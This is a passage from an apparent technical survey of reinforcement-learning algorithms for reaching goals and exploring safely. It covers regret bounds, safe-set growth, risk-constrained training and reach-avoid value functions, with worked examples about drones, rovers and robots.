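when every step has a positive cost. Their algorithm draws several possible models of the environment from its current beliefs and plans with the most favourable prediction for each action. Other kinds of algorithm had achieved the same bound before, and its first term matches the lower limit for any algorithm. With ten states, five actions, B = 6 and a million runs, the bound is about 45,000, or 0.045 per run. It doesn't contain c_min, and nothing in it grows exponentially.

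In this sense, regret is bounded even in problems with no PAC guarantee, although the bound grows with √K. The moored drone can wait longer and longer for a lift because regret counts costs, not samples, and the drone never has to declare which policy is best. Likewise, a robot with memory can wait until it falls into the corridor, and then incurs the cost of its wrong turns only once.

Low regret doesn't guarantee a policy that the operator can keep, however. In problems with a fixed deadline, the operator can pick one of the policies used in training at random and expect it to be good. Tarbouriech and colleagues explain that this fails in SSP problems because an algorithm may change its policy in the middle of a run. Suppose a robot starts in room 1, and the charging bay is beyond room 2. One policy moves the robot from room 1 to room 2 and from room 2 back to room 1. Another keeps it in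 room 1 but moves it from room 2 to the bay. An algorithm that uses the first policy for one step and then the second gets the robot to the bay in two steps, the fastest possible time. But if the robot follows either policy alone from room 1, it never arrives.

Chen and colleagues prove that when costs may be zero, the regret of any algorithm without prior knowledge must depend, in the worst case, on the best policy's hitting time. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Sparse Adversarial Costs* (2025) shows that when costs may change from run to run, regret can grow as D√(SAK) even if only one action in one state ever has a nonzero cost, because the agent still has to learn where its actions lead.

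### When the target is not known in advance

A drone's operators may not know during training which landing site will be clear in an emergency, so they could train it to reach every place within its range. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* studies this problem for all states that the best policy can reach within L steps on average. Its algorithm, AdaGoal, keeps an optimistic estimate of the distance to each state and a bound on that estimate's error. It repeatedly picks the state with the largest error bound among those that might lie within L steps, heads for it for a fixed number of steps, and then resets to the start. It stops when the error bounds for all these candidate states are at most ε.

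For ε of at most 1/S, AdaGoal needs on the order of L³SA/ε² steps, which nearly matches the paper's lower bound. With L = 6, ten states, five actions and ε = 0.02, this is 27 million steps. Chen and colleagues' worst-case bound for a single target gives the same figure if every step costs 1 and B = 6. Learning routes to all the nearby states can therefore take the same order of magnitude of samples as learning a route to one.

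To show how much the reset saves, the paper describes an environment with a junction that the agent rarely reaches. One action there leads to the goal, and any other leaves the agent stuck for a very long time. If the agent reaches the junction once in a million runs and a mistake there adds two million steps, ignoring the junction adds two steps to the average run. An agent that can reset can start again after a wrong turn, but without a reset, the learner has to find the junction before it can return a good policy.

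In one experiment, AdaGoal ran on a grid of 52 cells, with L set to 40. Each attempt to enter a second room had a 0.001 probability of success. Over 1,000 episodes, AdaGoal learned to ignore the cells in that room and concentrated on the most distant cells of the first. This was efficient, but if the only safe state had been in the second room, the agent would not have learned to reach it.

AdaGoal's bound grows with the total number of states, which is a drawback in a large environment where only a few are nearby. In 2012, Lim and Auer proposed the narrower aim of learning routes only to states that the agent can reach through states it has already learned to reach. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) explains that the wider aim can take exponentially many steps if the number of steps isn't allowed to grow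 much with the total number of states. But the narrower aim can exclude useful targets. Suppose a gust carries the drone to one of ten rooftops at random, and from each rooftop it can fly to the same pad. It always reaches the pad in two steps, but reaching a particular rooftop takes 19 steps on average, counting resets. With L = 3, a learner with the narrower aim never counts any rooftop as learned, so it doesn't learn the route to the pad either.

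Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, learn states in layers. The first layer contains only the start state. Each later layer adds the states that the agent can reach within L steps on average if it resets whenever it leaves the previous layers. Consider an example with 50 nearby states, five actions, up to four possible outcomes per action, L = 10 and an allowed error of 10%. Lim and Auer's algorithm needs on the order of a billion steps, and DisCo, the algorithm from the 2020 paper, needs 100 million. The layered algorithm needs one million, even if the rest of the environment has infinitely many states. Cai, Ma and Du (2022), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path*, proved the first lower bound for the problem, which is 250,000 steps in this example.

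Broad exploration also lets DisCo compute a policy later for any target among the states it has learned and for any positive costs, without exploring further. The policy's expected cost is within ε/c_min of the lowest possible, where c_min is the smallest of the chosen costs. For example, the drone could switch to a newly cleared landing site or avoid a street that has become costly to cross. With ε = 0.05 and c_min = 0.1, its expected cost would be within 0.5 of the lowest possible.

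An operator can also specify how much data the agent should collect about each action in each state. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) studies this for runs of fixed length that restart automatically. Suppose a robot can open one of two doors in each run. The left door always leads to room 1, and the right door leads to room 2 one time in ten. To collect 100 samples from each room, the robot needs about 1,100 runs on average, and should use the right door in about 1,000 of them. The paper's algorithm, CovGame, learns how to divide its runs in this way without knowing the probabilities. It repeatedly moves rewards towards the places with too few samples, and a standard learning algorithm steers the agent there.

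CovGame needs fewer runs when the environment is easier to navigate, sometimes far fewer than in the worst case. Al-Marjani and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of runs that holds even for an agent that knows every transition probability. For example, if the best policy reaches a state in only one run in a million, collecting a single sample there takes about a million runs on average.

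## How can an agent explore without losing its way back to safety?

AdaGoal and the layered algorithms can explore freely because their agents can reset to the start from anywhere. A real robot usually has no reset action. If it drives down a slope it cannot climb, it gets stuck at the bottom and its exploration ends, so it has to work out before each move whether it could get back.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate safe exploration with a novice pilot learning to fly a model helicopter. The pilot first lifts the helicopter just off the ground and puts it straight down again, then tries out the controls while staying low enough to land safely if the helicopter is shut down. Most exploration algorithms do not include this kind of precaution because their guarantees assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to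 any other. Moldovan and Abbeel drop this assumption and require the agent to remain able to return to safety.

### Getting home when recalled

The agent leaves a home state s₀ and explores with an outbound policy πₒ. At a random time T its operators recall it, perhaps because fuel is low, and it switches to a return policy πᵣ. The agent doesn't know the transition function P, so it works with a belief β, a probability distribution over the transition functions that might be true. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy satisfies

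E_β [ E_πₒ [ Pr(πᵣ reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the state the agent is in when the recall comes. If s₀ is a landing pad and δ is 0.98, the drone can land with probability 0.98 when its operators call it back.

This probability is an average over possible environments, outings and recall times. In the standard version, the recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ, so an outing lasts about 100 steps on average if γ is 0.99. The recall then has a 5% chance of coming after step 300, so a plan to drive into a pit at step 301 counts as 0.95-safe. The agent never carries out such a plan, because it replans after every step and each new plan must again put the pit about 300 steps away.

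### Why a list of safe places is not enough

Moldovan and Abbeel show that, in general, an agent can't be kept safe by a list of safe states and actions. Suppose a robot's home is on one side of an old bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing. A robot that crosses once, looks around and comes back when recalled has about a 98% chance of getting home. A robot that drives back and forth all day has an even chance of surviving 69 crossings. Both robots use the same action in the same states, so a list must either permit both policies or forbid both. Safety is therefore a property of policies, since it depends on how often the agent takes the risk.

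The agent also needs to know which way leads home, not just that one exists. Suppose a rover can drive down into a valley with two unmarked tracks leading out. One goes home and the other ends in a pit, and the rover has no idea which is which. In every environment the rover considers possible, some policy gets it home for certain. But it has to choose a policy without knowing which environment it is in, and any choice fails half the time. The formula handles this case correctly because it requires a single πᵣ that works across the whole belief.

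The agent also can't simply plan with its average estimate of each transition. For example, a gate might be equally likely to open on every push or on none. In the average model, each push opens the gate with probability 0.5, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get through eventually, but its real chance is 50% however often it pushes.

Checking δ-safety exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel's proof amounts to putting a row of gates, each with three doors, on a robot's way home. Hidden switches control the doors, and one switch may open a door at one gate while locking a door at another. The robot has a chance of getting home only if some setting of the switches leaves at least one door open at every gate. Deciding whether such a setting exists is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic. The difficulty comes from the links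 between distant doors, but an agent usually needs such links to learn about a place before going there.

### A stricter test that a computer can run

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hard problem by using the average model after all, but with a penalty wherever the agent is unsure:

σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a)) ].

The sum runs over the next states s′, and P̄ is the average transition probability under the belief. The average model with this penalty provably never overestimates the agent's chance of getting home.

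Suppose a gate either always opens or never opens, and the probability that it always opens is q. The penalty is then −2q(1 − q) per push. If q is 0.9, the penalty is −0.18, and the predicted chance v of getting through satisfies v = 0.9 + 0.1v − 0.18, which gives v = 0.8, while the true chance is 0.9. For any gate of this kind, the method predicts twice the true chance of failure. This caution may keep the agent away from places it could safely visit.

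The agent first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then uses linear programming to find the most informative outbound policy that still meets the limit δ.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a simulated rover exploring the terrain of a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. It made 15,000 moves at each safety level. They scored it by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

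| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the average model without the penalty did just as badly. In randomly generated grids, too, agents with the safety constraint explored more than those without it. Among the cautious rovers, however, stricter limits reduced exploration. The rover with δ = 0.70 learned nearly five times as much as the one with δ = 0.98, and at δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all.

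The limit applies to each plan separately. If a rover took the full 2% risk allowed on each of 100 plans, and these risks were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of still being able to get home.

### Growing a safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, aim for a guarantee that holds throughout training. Their agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not the safety score r(s) of each state, such as how firm the ground is. It must only visit states whose score is at least a threshold h. It starts from a *safe seed*, a set of states that it knows are safe and can move between freely.

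The agent can judge places it hasn't visited because the safety score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose the safety threshold is 2, L is 1 per metre, and the agent is confident that some point scores at least 5. Then everything within 3 metres of that point must score at least 2.

This alone doesn't make a state safe to visit. The floor of a crater may be perfectly firm although the rover can't climb back up the walls. The algorithm, SafeMDP, therefore adds a state to its safe set only if

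- the safety score is high enough, judging by measurements nearby,
- the agent can reach the state in one step from the current safe set, and
- the agent can return from it to the safe set through states that also score high enough.

SafeMDP models the score with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every state. It considers the states in the safe set where a good measurement might expand the set, and picks the one with the largest margin of error. The agent takes the shortest safe path there, measures the score and updates the set. Exploration stops when no state that might expand the set has a margin of error above a tolerance ε.

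Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds the entire region that it can safely explore, up to the tolerance. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, so a smaller δ gives a stronger guarantee, whereas in Moldovan and Abbeel's formula a larger δ does. The agent needs a finite number of measurements, which grows with the size of the region and with 1/ε², and is larger if the score can change abruptly.

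In their experiment, a simulated rover explored a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. After 525 measurements it had explored over 80% of the safely reachable region. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck. A version that assumed it could always return and didn't use the safety score crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Another version met both requirements but didn't look for places where the safe set might grow, and it explored only a small part of the region.

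The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because the researchers used much narrower margins of error than the proof requires. They did so because the required margins make the agent very conservative. By the end of the run, the margins required for a 5% permitted chance of failure would have been hundreds of times wider than the ones they used.

### Practising somewhere harmless

SafeMDP requires the outcome of every action to be known in advance, which is not possible for a drone in gusty air. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) removes this requirement. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a similar rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two skyscrapers.

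Their agent knows which actions do immediate harm, but not which ones lead to harm later. It also has a list of analogies. For two state-action pairs (s, a) and (s̃, ã), the list matches each next state s′ of one with a next state α(s′) of the other, and gives a limit Δ on how much their probabilities can differ in total:

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ.

For the two ropes, α matches each position on the low rope with the same position on the high one. If the ropes behave identically, Δ is 0, and everything the walker learns on the low rope applies to the high one.

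The algorithm, called ASE, works out the best route that might exist given its data so far. It follows this route if it has already proved every step safe. Otherwise it looks for safe actions that are analogous to the unproven steps, practises those, then tries again to prove the route safe. It therefore spends little effort on parts of the environment irrelevant to its task.

The proof also assumes that the agent starts with a safe set, as in SafeMDP, can move around any safe region reasonably quickly, and knows p_min. Finally, for every action just outside the safe set that the agent could safely take, each step of the way back must have an analogue inside the set with Δ at most p_min/4. With an analogy this close, the agent can't miss a possible outcome, because every possible outcome has a probability of at least p_min.

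Under these assumptions, Roderick and colleagues prove that with high probability the agent never takes a harmful action, however long it runs. They also prove that the number of steps on which it performs noticeably worse than the best safe policy is polynomial, though the polynomial is large. For ten states, two actions, an allowed error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent may try each action in each state about 90 million times, ignoring constants. The paper presents the theorem as proof that the two guarantees are compatible and does not claim that the bound is tight.

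The experiments used a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous cells and a simple platform game. ASE and the other algorithms restricted to the proven safe set never entered a dangerous state. Among algorithms without this restriction, the most careful entered an average of 85 dangerous states in the grid and 83 in the game, while the least careful entered 5,016 and 768. These algorithms could all use the analogies, so analogies alone did not keep them out of dangerous states.

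### Keeping the risk below a limit during training

An operator may be willing to accept some risk of harm on each run. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, study an agent that must reach a goal as cheaply as possible while meeting the condition

Pr(the agent enters an unsafe state before the goal) ≤ p

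on every run, including training runs. The regret-free algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues sets no such limit on each training run. An unsafe state here is one that the agent can leave again, such as a patch of closed airspace. In an earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (2024), the same researchers assumed that entering an unsafe state ended the run.

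The agent starts with a cautious baseline policy. For each state next to an unsafe one, the operator names an action whose immediate risk is at most h. This limit is no more than p/T, where p is the risk allowed over a whole run and T is a known limit on the run's length. The baseline takes the named action with probability at least (1 − p/T)/(1 − h) and can act at random in all other states. If p is 0.1, T is 20 and h is 0.001, the minimum probability is about 0.996. The risk per step is then at most 0.005, which adds up to at most 0.1 over 20 steps. The 2024 paper required actions with no immediate risk.

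Before each run, the first algorithm, pSRL, estimates the transition probabilities and their margins of error. It then solves a linear program for the expected number of times the agent will take each action. It is optimistic about cost, choosing the most favourable model that fits the data and giving a bonus for unfamiliar actions. About risk it is pessimistic, and requires

Σ n(x, a) × (κ̂(x, a) + 3ε̂(x, a)) ≤ p,

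where n(x, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state x before first entering an unsafe state, κ̂ is the estimated risk of entering one immediately, and ε̂ is the margin of error. An action that the agent expects to take twice, with an estimated risk of 1% and a margin of 0.5%, uses up 5 percentage points of the allowance. If no policy meets the condition, the agent follows the baseline.

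At first no policy will meet this condition, because the margins are too wide. With five states, two actions, 10,000 planned runs and δ = 0.01, 3ε̂ stays above 0.5 for any action until the agent has tried that action about 2,350 times. So even with a risk limit of 50%, the agent has to follow the baseline for thousands of runs before it can use a policy of its own.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policies stay within the risk limit. Over K runs, the extra cost compared with the best policy that meets the limit is at most on the order of

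(1/(p − pₛ)) × S√(AT³K),

where pₛ is the risk of the baseline and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If the limit is 10% and the baseline's risk is 9%, the first factor is 100. To get the same bound on the average extra cost per run, the agent then needs 10,000 times as many runs as it would with a factor of 1.

The second algorithm, ER-pSRL, replaces the exploration bonus with an entropy term, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices over several actions. The solution to a linear program normally lies at a corner of the set of permitted policies, so a small change in the data can make the policy jump to another corner. With the entropy term, the solution changes smoothly. The risk condition stays the same. The factor 1/(p − pₛ) disappears from the regret bound but remains in the algorithm, where the weight on the entropy term is proportional to it. The bound is still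 weak. With five states, two actions and T = 5, it guarantees an average regret below 0.01 only after about 60 million runs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In the paper's one experiment, which had five states, ER-pSRL had a lower total regret than pSRL and varied much less from run to run. Both kept the risk below the 50% limit. Telling the agent which states lie next to the unsafe one reduced the regret further. But reaching the unsafe state ended the run, so the experiment didn't test the paper's new feature, recoverable unsafe states. The risk limit also permits avoidable failures. The transition probabilities imply that the optimal policy ends in the unsafe state in half of all runs because a risky action has a lower cost, even though another policy always reaches the goal.

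The theory also leaves out the search for the goal, because it assumes that every policy reaches the goal within T steps. This rules out a drone that can hover. The paper derives T from the assumption that every policy arrives with probability one, but that assumption doesn't guarantee a fixed limit on the number of steps. The creeping drone from the toy model arrives with probability one but may need any number of attempts. The regret bounds therefore measure the loss incurred while learning a low-cost and sufficiently safe route when arrival is already certain.

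### Starting from a cautious policy

A baseline policy can also come from a simulator or old records. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call such a policy a *prior* and use it as a fallback. Their SOOPER algorithm limits the expected total of a cost that measures harm, with later costs discounted. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the later cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the prior. If the total reaches the limit d, the prior takes over. For example, with d = 1 and a cost so far of 0.6, the agent may take an action with an estimated later cost of 0.3 but not one with an estimate of 0.5.

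The agent plans its own policy in a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior when it can do better on its own. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. Visiting them makes later cost estimates less pessimistic, which allows more policies.

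Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the cost limit in every episode and its average regret approaches zero. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty, and a prior that, from every state, incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. In practice SOOPER uses neural networks, which the proof does not cover. It stayed within the limit on five simulated tasks and on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the prior's reward. The theory relies on resets between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single unbroken run to future work.

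### Starting without any safe action

If the agent knows no safe action, it can't avoid all harm. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) work out how much harm is unavoidable. Each state has an unknown cost. Whenever the agent enters a state whose cost is above a threshold, the excess counts as a violation, and safe steps don't offset it.

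SafeMDP treats a state as unsafe until it has evidence to the contrary. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, called SUCBVI, does the opposite. Like the barrier learner described earlier, it also works backwards from the states it has found to be unsafe. Over T steps in runs of H steps each, the total violation is at most on the order of

√(ST) + S²AH².

The second term comes from surprises, which occur when an action leads to a next state that the agent has never seen it lead to at that step of the run. With H steps per run, there can be at most S²AH surprises in total, and each can spoil the rest of its run. With ten states, two actions and runs of 20 steps, that means at most 4,000 surprises and 80,000 spoiled steps.

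They also prove that any algorithm with reasonably low regret in every environment must incur violations on the order of √(ST) in some environment. The average violation per step approaches zero as T grows, but in the worst case the total grows without bound. This may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into walls, but not for a drone that wrecks itself, because the bound assumes that the agent can start a new run after every violation.

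### What each method has to know

Every method guaranteed to avoid or limit harm from the first step starts with some knowledge of what is safe and needs further knowledge to extend it.

| Method | Safe starting point | Further knowledge | Promise during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A home state | A belief about the environment that links different places | Each plan allows a return with probability at least δ |
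| Turchetta and colleagues | A connected set of safe states | Exact effects of actions, a smooth safety score | Probably no unsafe state, ever |
| Roderick and colleagues | A connected set of safe actions | Analogies, p_min, which actions do immediate harm | Probably no harmful action, ever |
| Mazumdar and colleagues | A low-risk action in each state next to danger | A time limit within which every policy arrives | Risk of at most p on each run |
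| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy for every state | Smooth dynamics | Expected cost within a limit in each episode |
| Xiong and colleagues | None, but the start must allow harm to be avoided | The length of a run | Total harm grows more slowly than the number of steps |

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for terrain, where nearby points have similar heights, but less reasonable for a car at the edge of a road, where a small movement can send it over. Analogies can handle sudden changes, but someone has to supply them, and a wrong one can mislead the agent about actions it has never tried. A baseline policy is often the easiest to obtain, since many machines already have a cautious controller. It is also a strong form of knowledge, because it specifies what to do in every state where danger is near.

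### When the target lies outside the safe region

None of these methods guarantees that the agent will reach a target if it can't explore its way there safely. Turchetta and colleagues define the largest region that any algorithm could classify as safe from a given seed without entering an unsafe state. If the landing pad is outside this region, SafeMDP will finish exploring and stop without reaching it.

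The pad may be outside because every route to it is unsafe, or because the agent can't prove that a safe route is safe. Suppose the threshold is 2, L is 1 per metre and the tolerance is 0.1. From ground that scores 2.3, the agent can prove only that the next 0.2 metres are safe. If its map consists of one-metre squares, it stops there, even if the next square scores 2.2 and the pad is just beyond it. A finer map or a better estimate of how quickly the ground changes might let it continue. An agent using SafeMDP can't distinguish these cases, because in both it has not proved the next square safe.

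A target can also be outside the region because the agent can't leave once it gets there. A glider, for example, can land in a valley but can't take off again. Roderick and colleagues call such places "safe islands" and exclude them because an agent that lands on one may be stuck with a poor policy forever. This makes sense for an agent whose task is to collect rewards. But if an agent is required to end up somewhere safe, this rule can exclude the state it is supposed to reach, since a landed, parked or switched-off machine may not be able to start again by itself. The operator can fix this by counting each acceptable final state as home. If a crew retrieves the glider after every landing, for instance, the model can include an action that leads from the valley back to the airfield.

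If the target is outside for any other reason, the agent needs more information from its operators or has to take a risk. Moldovan and Abbeel's method lets the operators choose how much risk to allow by lowering δ. An agent that can safely stay where it is can also decline the risk, but then it never reaches the target.

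## How do neural-network methods learn to reach safety and avoid hazards?

Most of the algorithms with guarantees keep a separate record for each state, and a real drone has far too many states for this. If each of its three position and three velocity coordinates can take 100 values, there are a trillion combinations. Researchers therefore train neural networks, which can use the drone's experience of similar states to estimate the value of one it has never visited. This makes learning possible in large environments, but most of the proofs no longer apply, and the drone still has to find the pad.

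### No signal until the first arrival

If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a safe state, it learns nothing from rewards until it first gets there by chance. In the six-room corridor, a robot that picks doors at random takes 19,530 steps on average to do so.

The problem gets worse if the agent is also penalized for using energy, because it learns that moving brings a penalty long before it learns that moving can achieve anything. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent may stay near its starting point.

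### Scoring a run by distance

Hsu and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with a score based on two distances. Each state s has a target margin l(s), which is the distance to the target and is zero or negative inside it. It also has a hazard margin g(s), which is positive inside a forbidden region and negative outside. A hazard margin of −3 means that the nearest hazard is 3 metres away. The score of a run is

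min over τ of max{ l(s_τ), g(s₀), …, g(s_τ) }.

For each step τ, the formula takes the larger of the target margin at that step and the worst hazard margin so far. The score is the lowest of these numbers. It is zero or negative exactly when the run reaches the target without first entering a forbidden region.

Let V(s) be the lowest score the agent can get from state s. If actions always have the same effect, then

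V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min V(s′) } },

where the inner minimum runs over the states s′ that the agent can move to next. Suppose a drone can be in three positions, and at each step it can stay or move one position closer to the pad.

| Position | Target margin l | Hazard margin g |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 2 | −3 |
| Near | 1 | −0.5 |
| Pad | −1 | −2 |

On the pad, V is max{−2, −1} = −1. In the near position it is max{−0.5, min{1, −1}} = −0.5, and in the far position it is max{−3, min{2, −0.5}} = −0.5. So the drone can reach the pad from the far position while staying at least half a metre from any hazard. If a crane blocked the near position and raised the hazard margin there to +0.5, V would be +0.5 in both the near and far positions, so neither would have a safe route to the pad.

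The equation also has false solutions. If the agent believes that V is −3 in the far position, staying there seems to confirm it, since max{−3, min{2, −3}} = −3. The agent would think it had succeeded by hovering. Hsu and colleagues remove the false solutions by discounting:

V(s) ← (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min V(s′) } }.

It is as if the run ended at each step with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the current margins would count. With γ = 0.9, suppose each position's estimate starts at the larger of its margins, giving 2, 1 and −1. The first round of updates changes the near position's estimate to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35 and the far position's to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. The second round changes the far position's estimate to 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.35) = −0.115, and after that nothing changes. If the far position's estimate had started at the false value of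 −3, nine rounds would have corrected it.

This score gives the drone some guidance before it reaches the pad. The near position starts with a better score than the far one, so moving closer already looks better than staying. But distance can be a poor measure of progress. If a wall separates the drone from the pad, a run that stops against the wall, 1 metre from the pad, scores better than a run that sets off around the wall and ends 5 metres away.

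Discounting makes the estimates cautious. With γ = 0.8, the far position's value is +0.24, which wrongly implies that the agent can't reach the pad from there. Hsu and colleagues prove that the errors are always in this direction and disappear as γ approaches 1. But raising γ also slows learning, because each round is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.99, shrinking that error a hundredfold can take 459 rounds. Hsu and colleagues found that networks learned poorly if γ started that high, so in their harder tasks they started it at 0.8 and repeatedly halved its distance from 1.

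They also prove that a table-based version learns the right values with probability one if the agent explores forever and starts some of its runs in random states. The proof doesn't bound the number of steps this takes, and it doesn't cover neural networks.

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simple video game about steering a spacecraft with three engines. In their version, the craft had to reach a square region in mid-air without touching the ground or the edges of the screen. After 5 million network updates, the false-success rate was 20% and the false-failure rate was 4%. A false success is a state from which the network predicts that its policy will succeed, but the policy fails. The exact discounted values would never indicate success where none was possible, so such errors come from the network's approximation.

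One proposed check is to run the policy in a simulator from the state in question and trust the result instead of the network's prediction. For a simulated car, this reduced the false-success rate from 6–8% to zero, but it requires an accurate simulator.

### Certificates for the probability of arrival

In a random environment, the average of such scores is a poor measure of the chance of success. Suppose the toy drone's drop action scores −1 when the drone lands, which happens 95% of the time, and +10 when it crashes. The average is −0.45, which looks like success. If the designer had scored a crash as +50, the average would be +1.55, which looks like failure, even though the drone would land just as often.

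Pan and colleagues fix the scores so that the average is tied to a probability. They set l to −M in the target and to any positive number elsewhere, such as the distance. They set g to M in forbidden states and −M elsewhere. For a fixed policy, they then solve

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ E[V(s′)] } }.

If V(s) is negative, the policy reaches the target safely from s with probability at least −V(s)/M. Pan and colleagues call such a lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate.

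With M = 1 and γ = 0.999, as in the experiments, dropping at once has V = 0.999 × (−0.95 + 0.05) ≈ −0.90. The certificate therefore guarantees a 90% chance of landing, although the true chance is 95%. The bound is low mainly because it subtracts the 5% chance of crashing from the chance of landing. Discounting also lowers the bound for slow policies, so a policy that always lands after 1,000 steps gets a certificate of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

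The RAPCPO algorithm therefore divides the certificate by a compensation factor, the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. For the 1,000-step policy, this gives the correct answer of 100%. However, the corrected number is an estimate, no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

The operator chooses a required probability of arrival, p. Where the estimated probability is below p, RAPCPO only tries to make arrival more likely. Where it is above p, RAPCPO also reduces the cost. If lowering the cost would make arrival less likely, RAPCPO removes the conflicting part of each adjustment.

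Pan and colleagues compared this formula with one that rewards only arrival. They used the compensation factor and the same number of training iterations with both formulas. The first two tasks in the table involve walking robots with 10% noise on their actions.

| Task | Reached the target, arrival signal only | Reached the target, new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 44% | 80% |
| One-legged robot | 32% | 94% |
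| Point robot | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the distance. For a drone that hovers forever, V = 0 solves the equation however far away the pad is, so hovering closer doesn't improve the exact value. The distance only limits how high an estimate can rise, which matters near hazards and while the network's early estimates are still wrong. The new formula also treats entering a forbidden state as a loss, whereas the simpler one treats it like never arriving.

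With equal training, RAPCPO reached the target in 78% of runs with the point robot, against 62% for RC-PPO, an earlier method designed for environments without randomness. RAPCPO's average cost was 62, compared with 108 for RC-PPO and 133 for RESPO. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Ganai, Gong and colleagues, introduced RESPO, which estimates the probability that a policy will ever break a safety constraint. RESPO does not separately estimate whether the policy will reach the target, so reaching it matters only through the reward. Some other baselines had fairly low costs, but often because they stayed somewhere safe and did not finish the task.

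The one-legged robot hardly moved when p = 0. Values of p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high arrival rates at moderate cost, while higher values increased the cost sharply with little gain in reliability. The main experiments used p = 0.5 and took at most an hour of training per task on one graphics card. The paper's convergence proof guarantees only a locally optimal policy, which may not reach the target.

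### Learning the probability directly

Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, estimate the arrival probability without discounting. Their method, PVF, judges a policy that someone else has supplied. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, PVF updates

V(s) ← V(s) + α(y − V(s)),

where α is a learning rate and y is 1 if s is in the target, 0 if s is forbidden, and V(s′) otherwise. This is temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction moves towards the next one. For the creeping drone, the estimate settles where V = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9V, which gives the correct value of 1.

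The method assumes that every run eventually reaches the target or a forbidden state. A drone that always holds its position reaches neither. Its value equation is V = V, which any value satisfies, so the estimate can stay at its initial value.

Fontanari and colleagues also show why a network needs to learn from arrivals even if its operators care only about avoiding failure. They trained a version on a one-legged robot using only falls as a signal. The network classified every state as unsafe, although in about a quarter of the tested states the robot was at least 99% likely to succeed. This happened because falls lowered the network's estimates towards 0 and no other signal raised them.

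They compared PVF with a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step. In one simple example, the worst-case method found no way to reach the target from anywhere outside it, although the system would often reach it under ordinary random disturbances. In two larger simulations, a drone race and the one-legged robot, PVF generally classified states more accurately. The comparison used 4,000 simulated runs from each of 1,000 test states per system. But PVF took 8.5 hours on the robot, including two hours of data collection, while the worst-case method took six minutes.

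PVF's estimates were less reliable in states that another policy visited. In another test, the robot switched from a fast policy to a more cautious one whenever the estimated chance of success fell below 99%. It succeeded in 97.2% of runs, up from 90.8% without switching but below the intended 99%.

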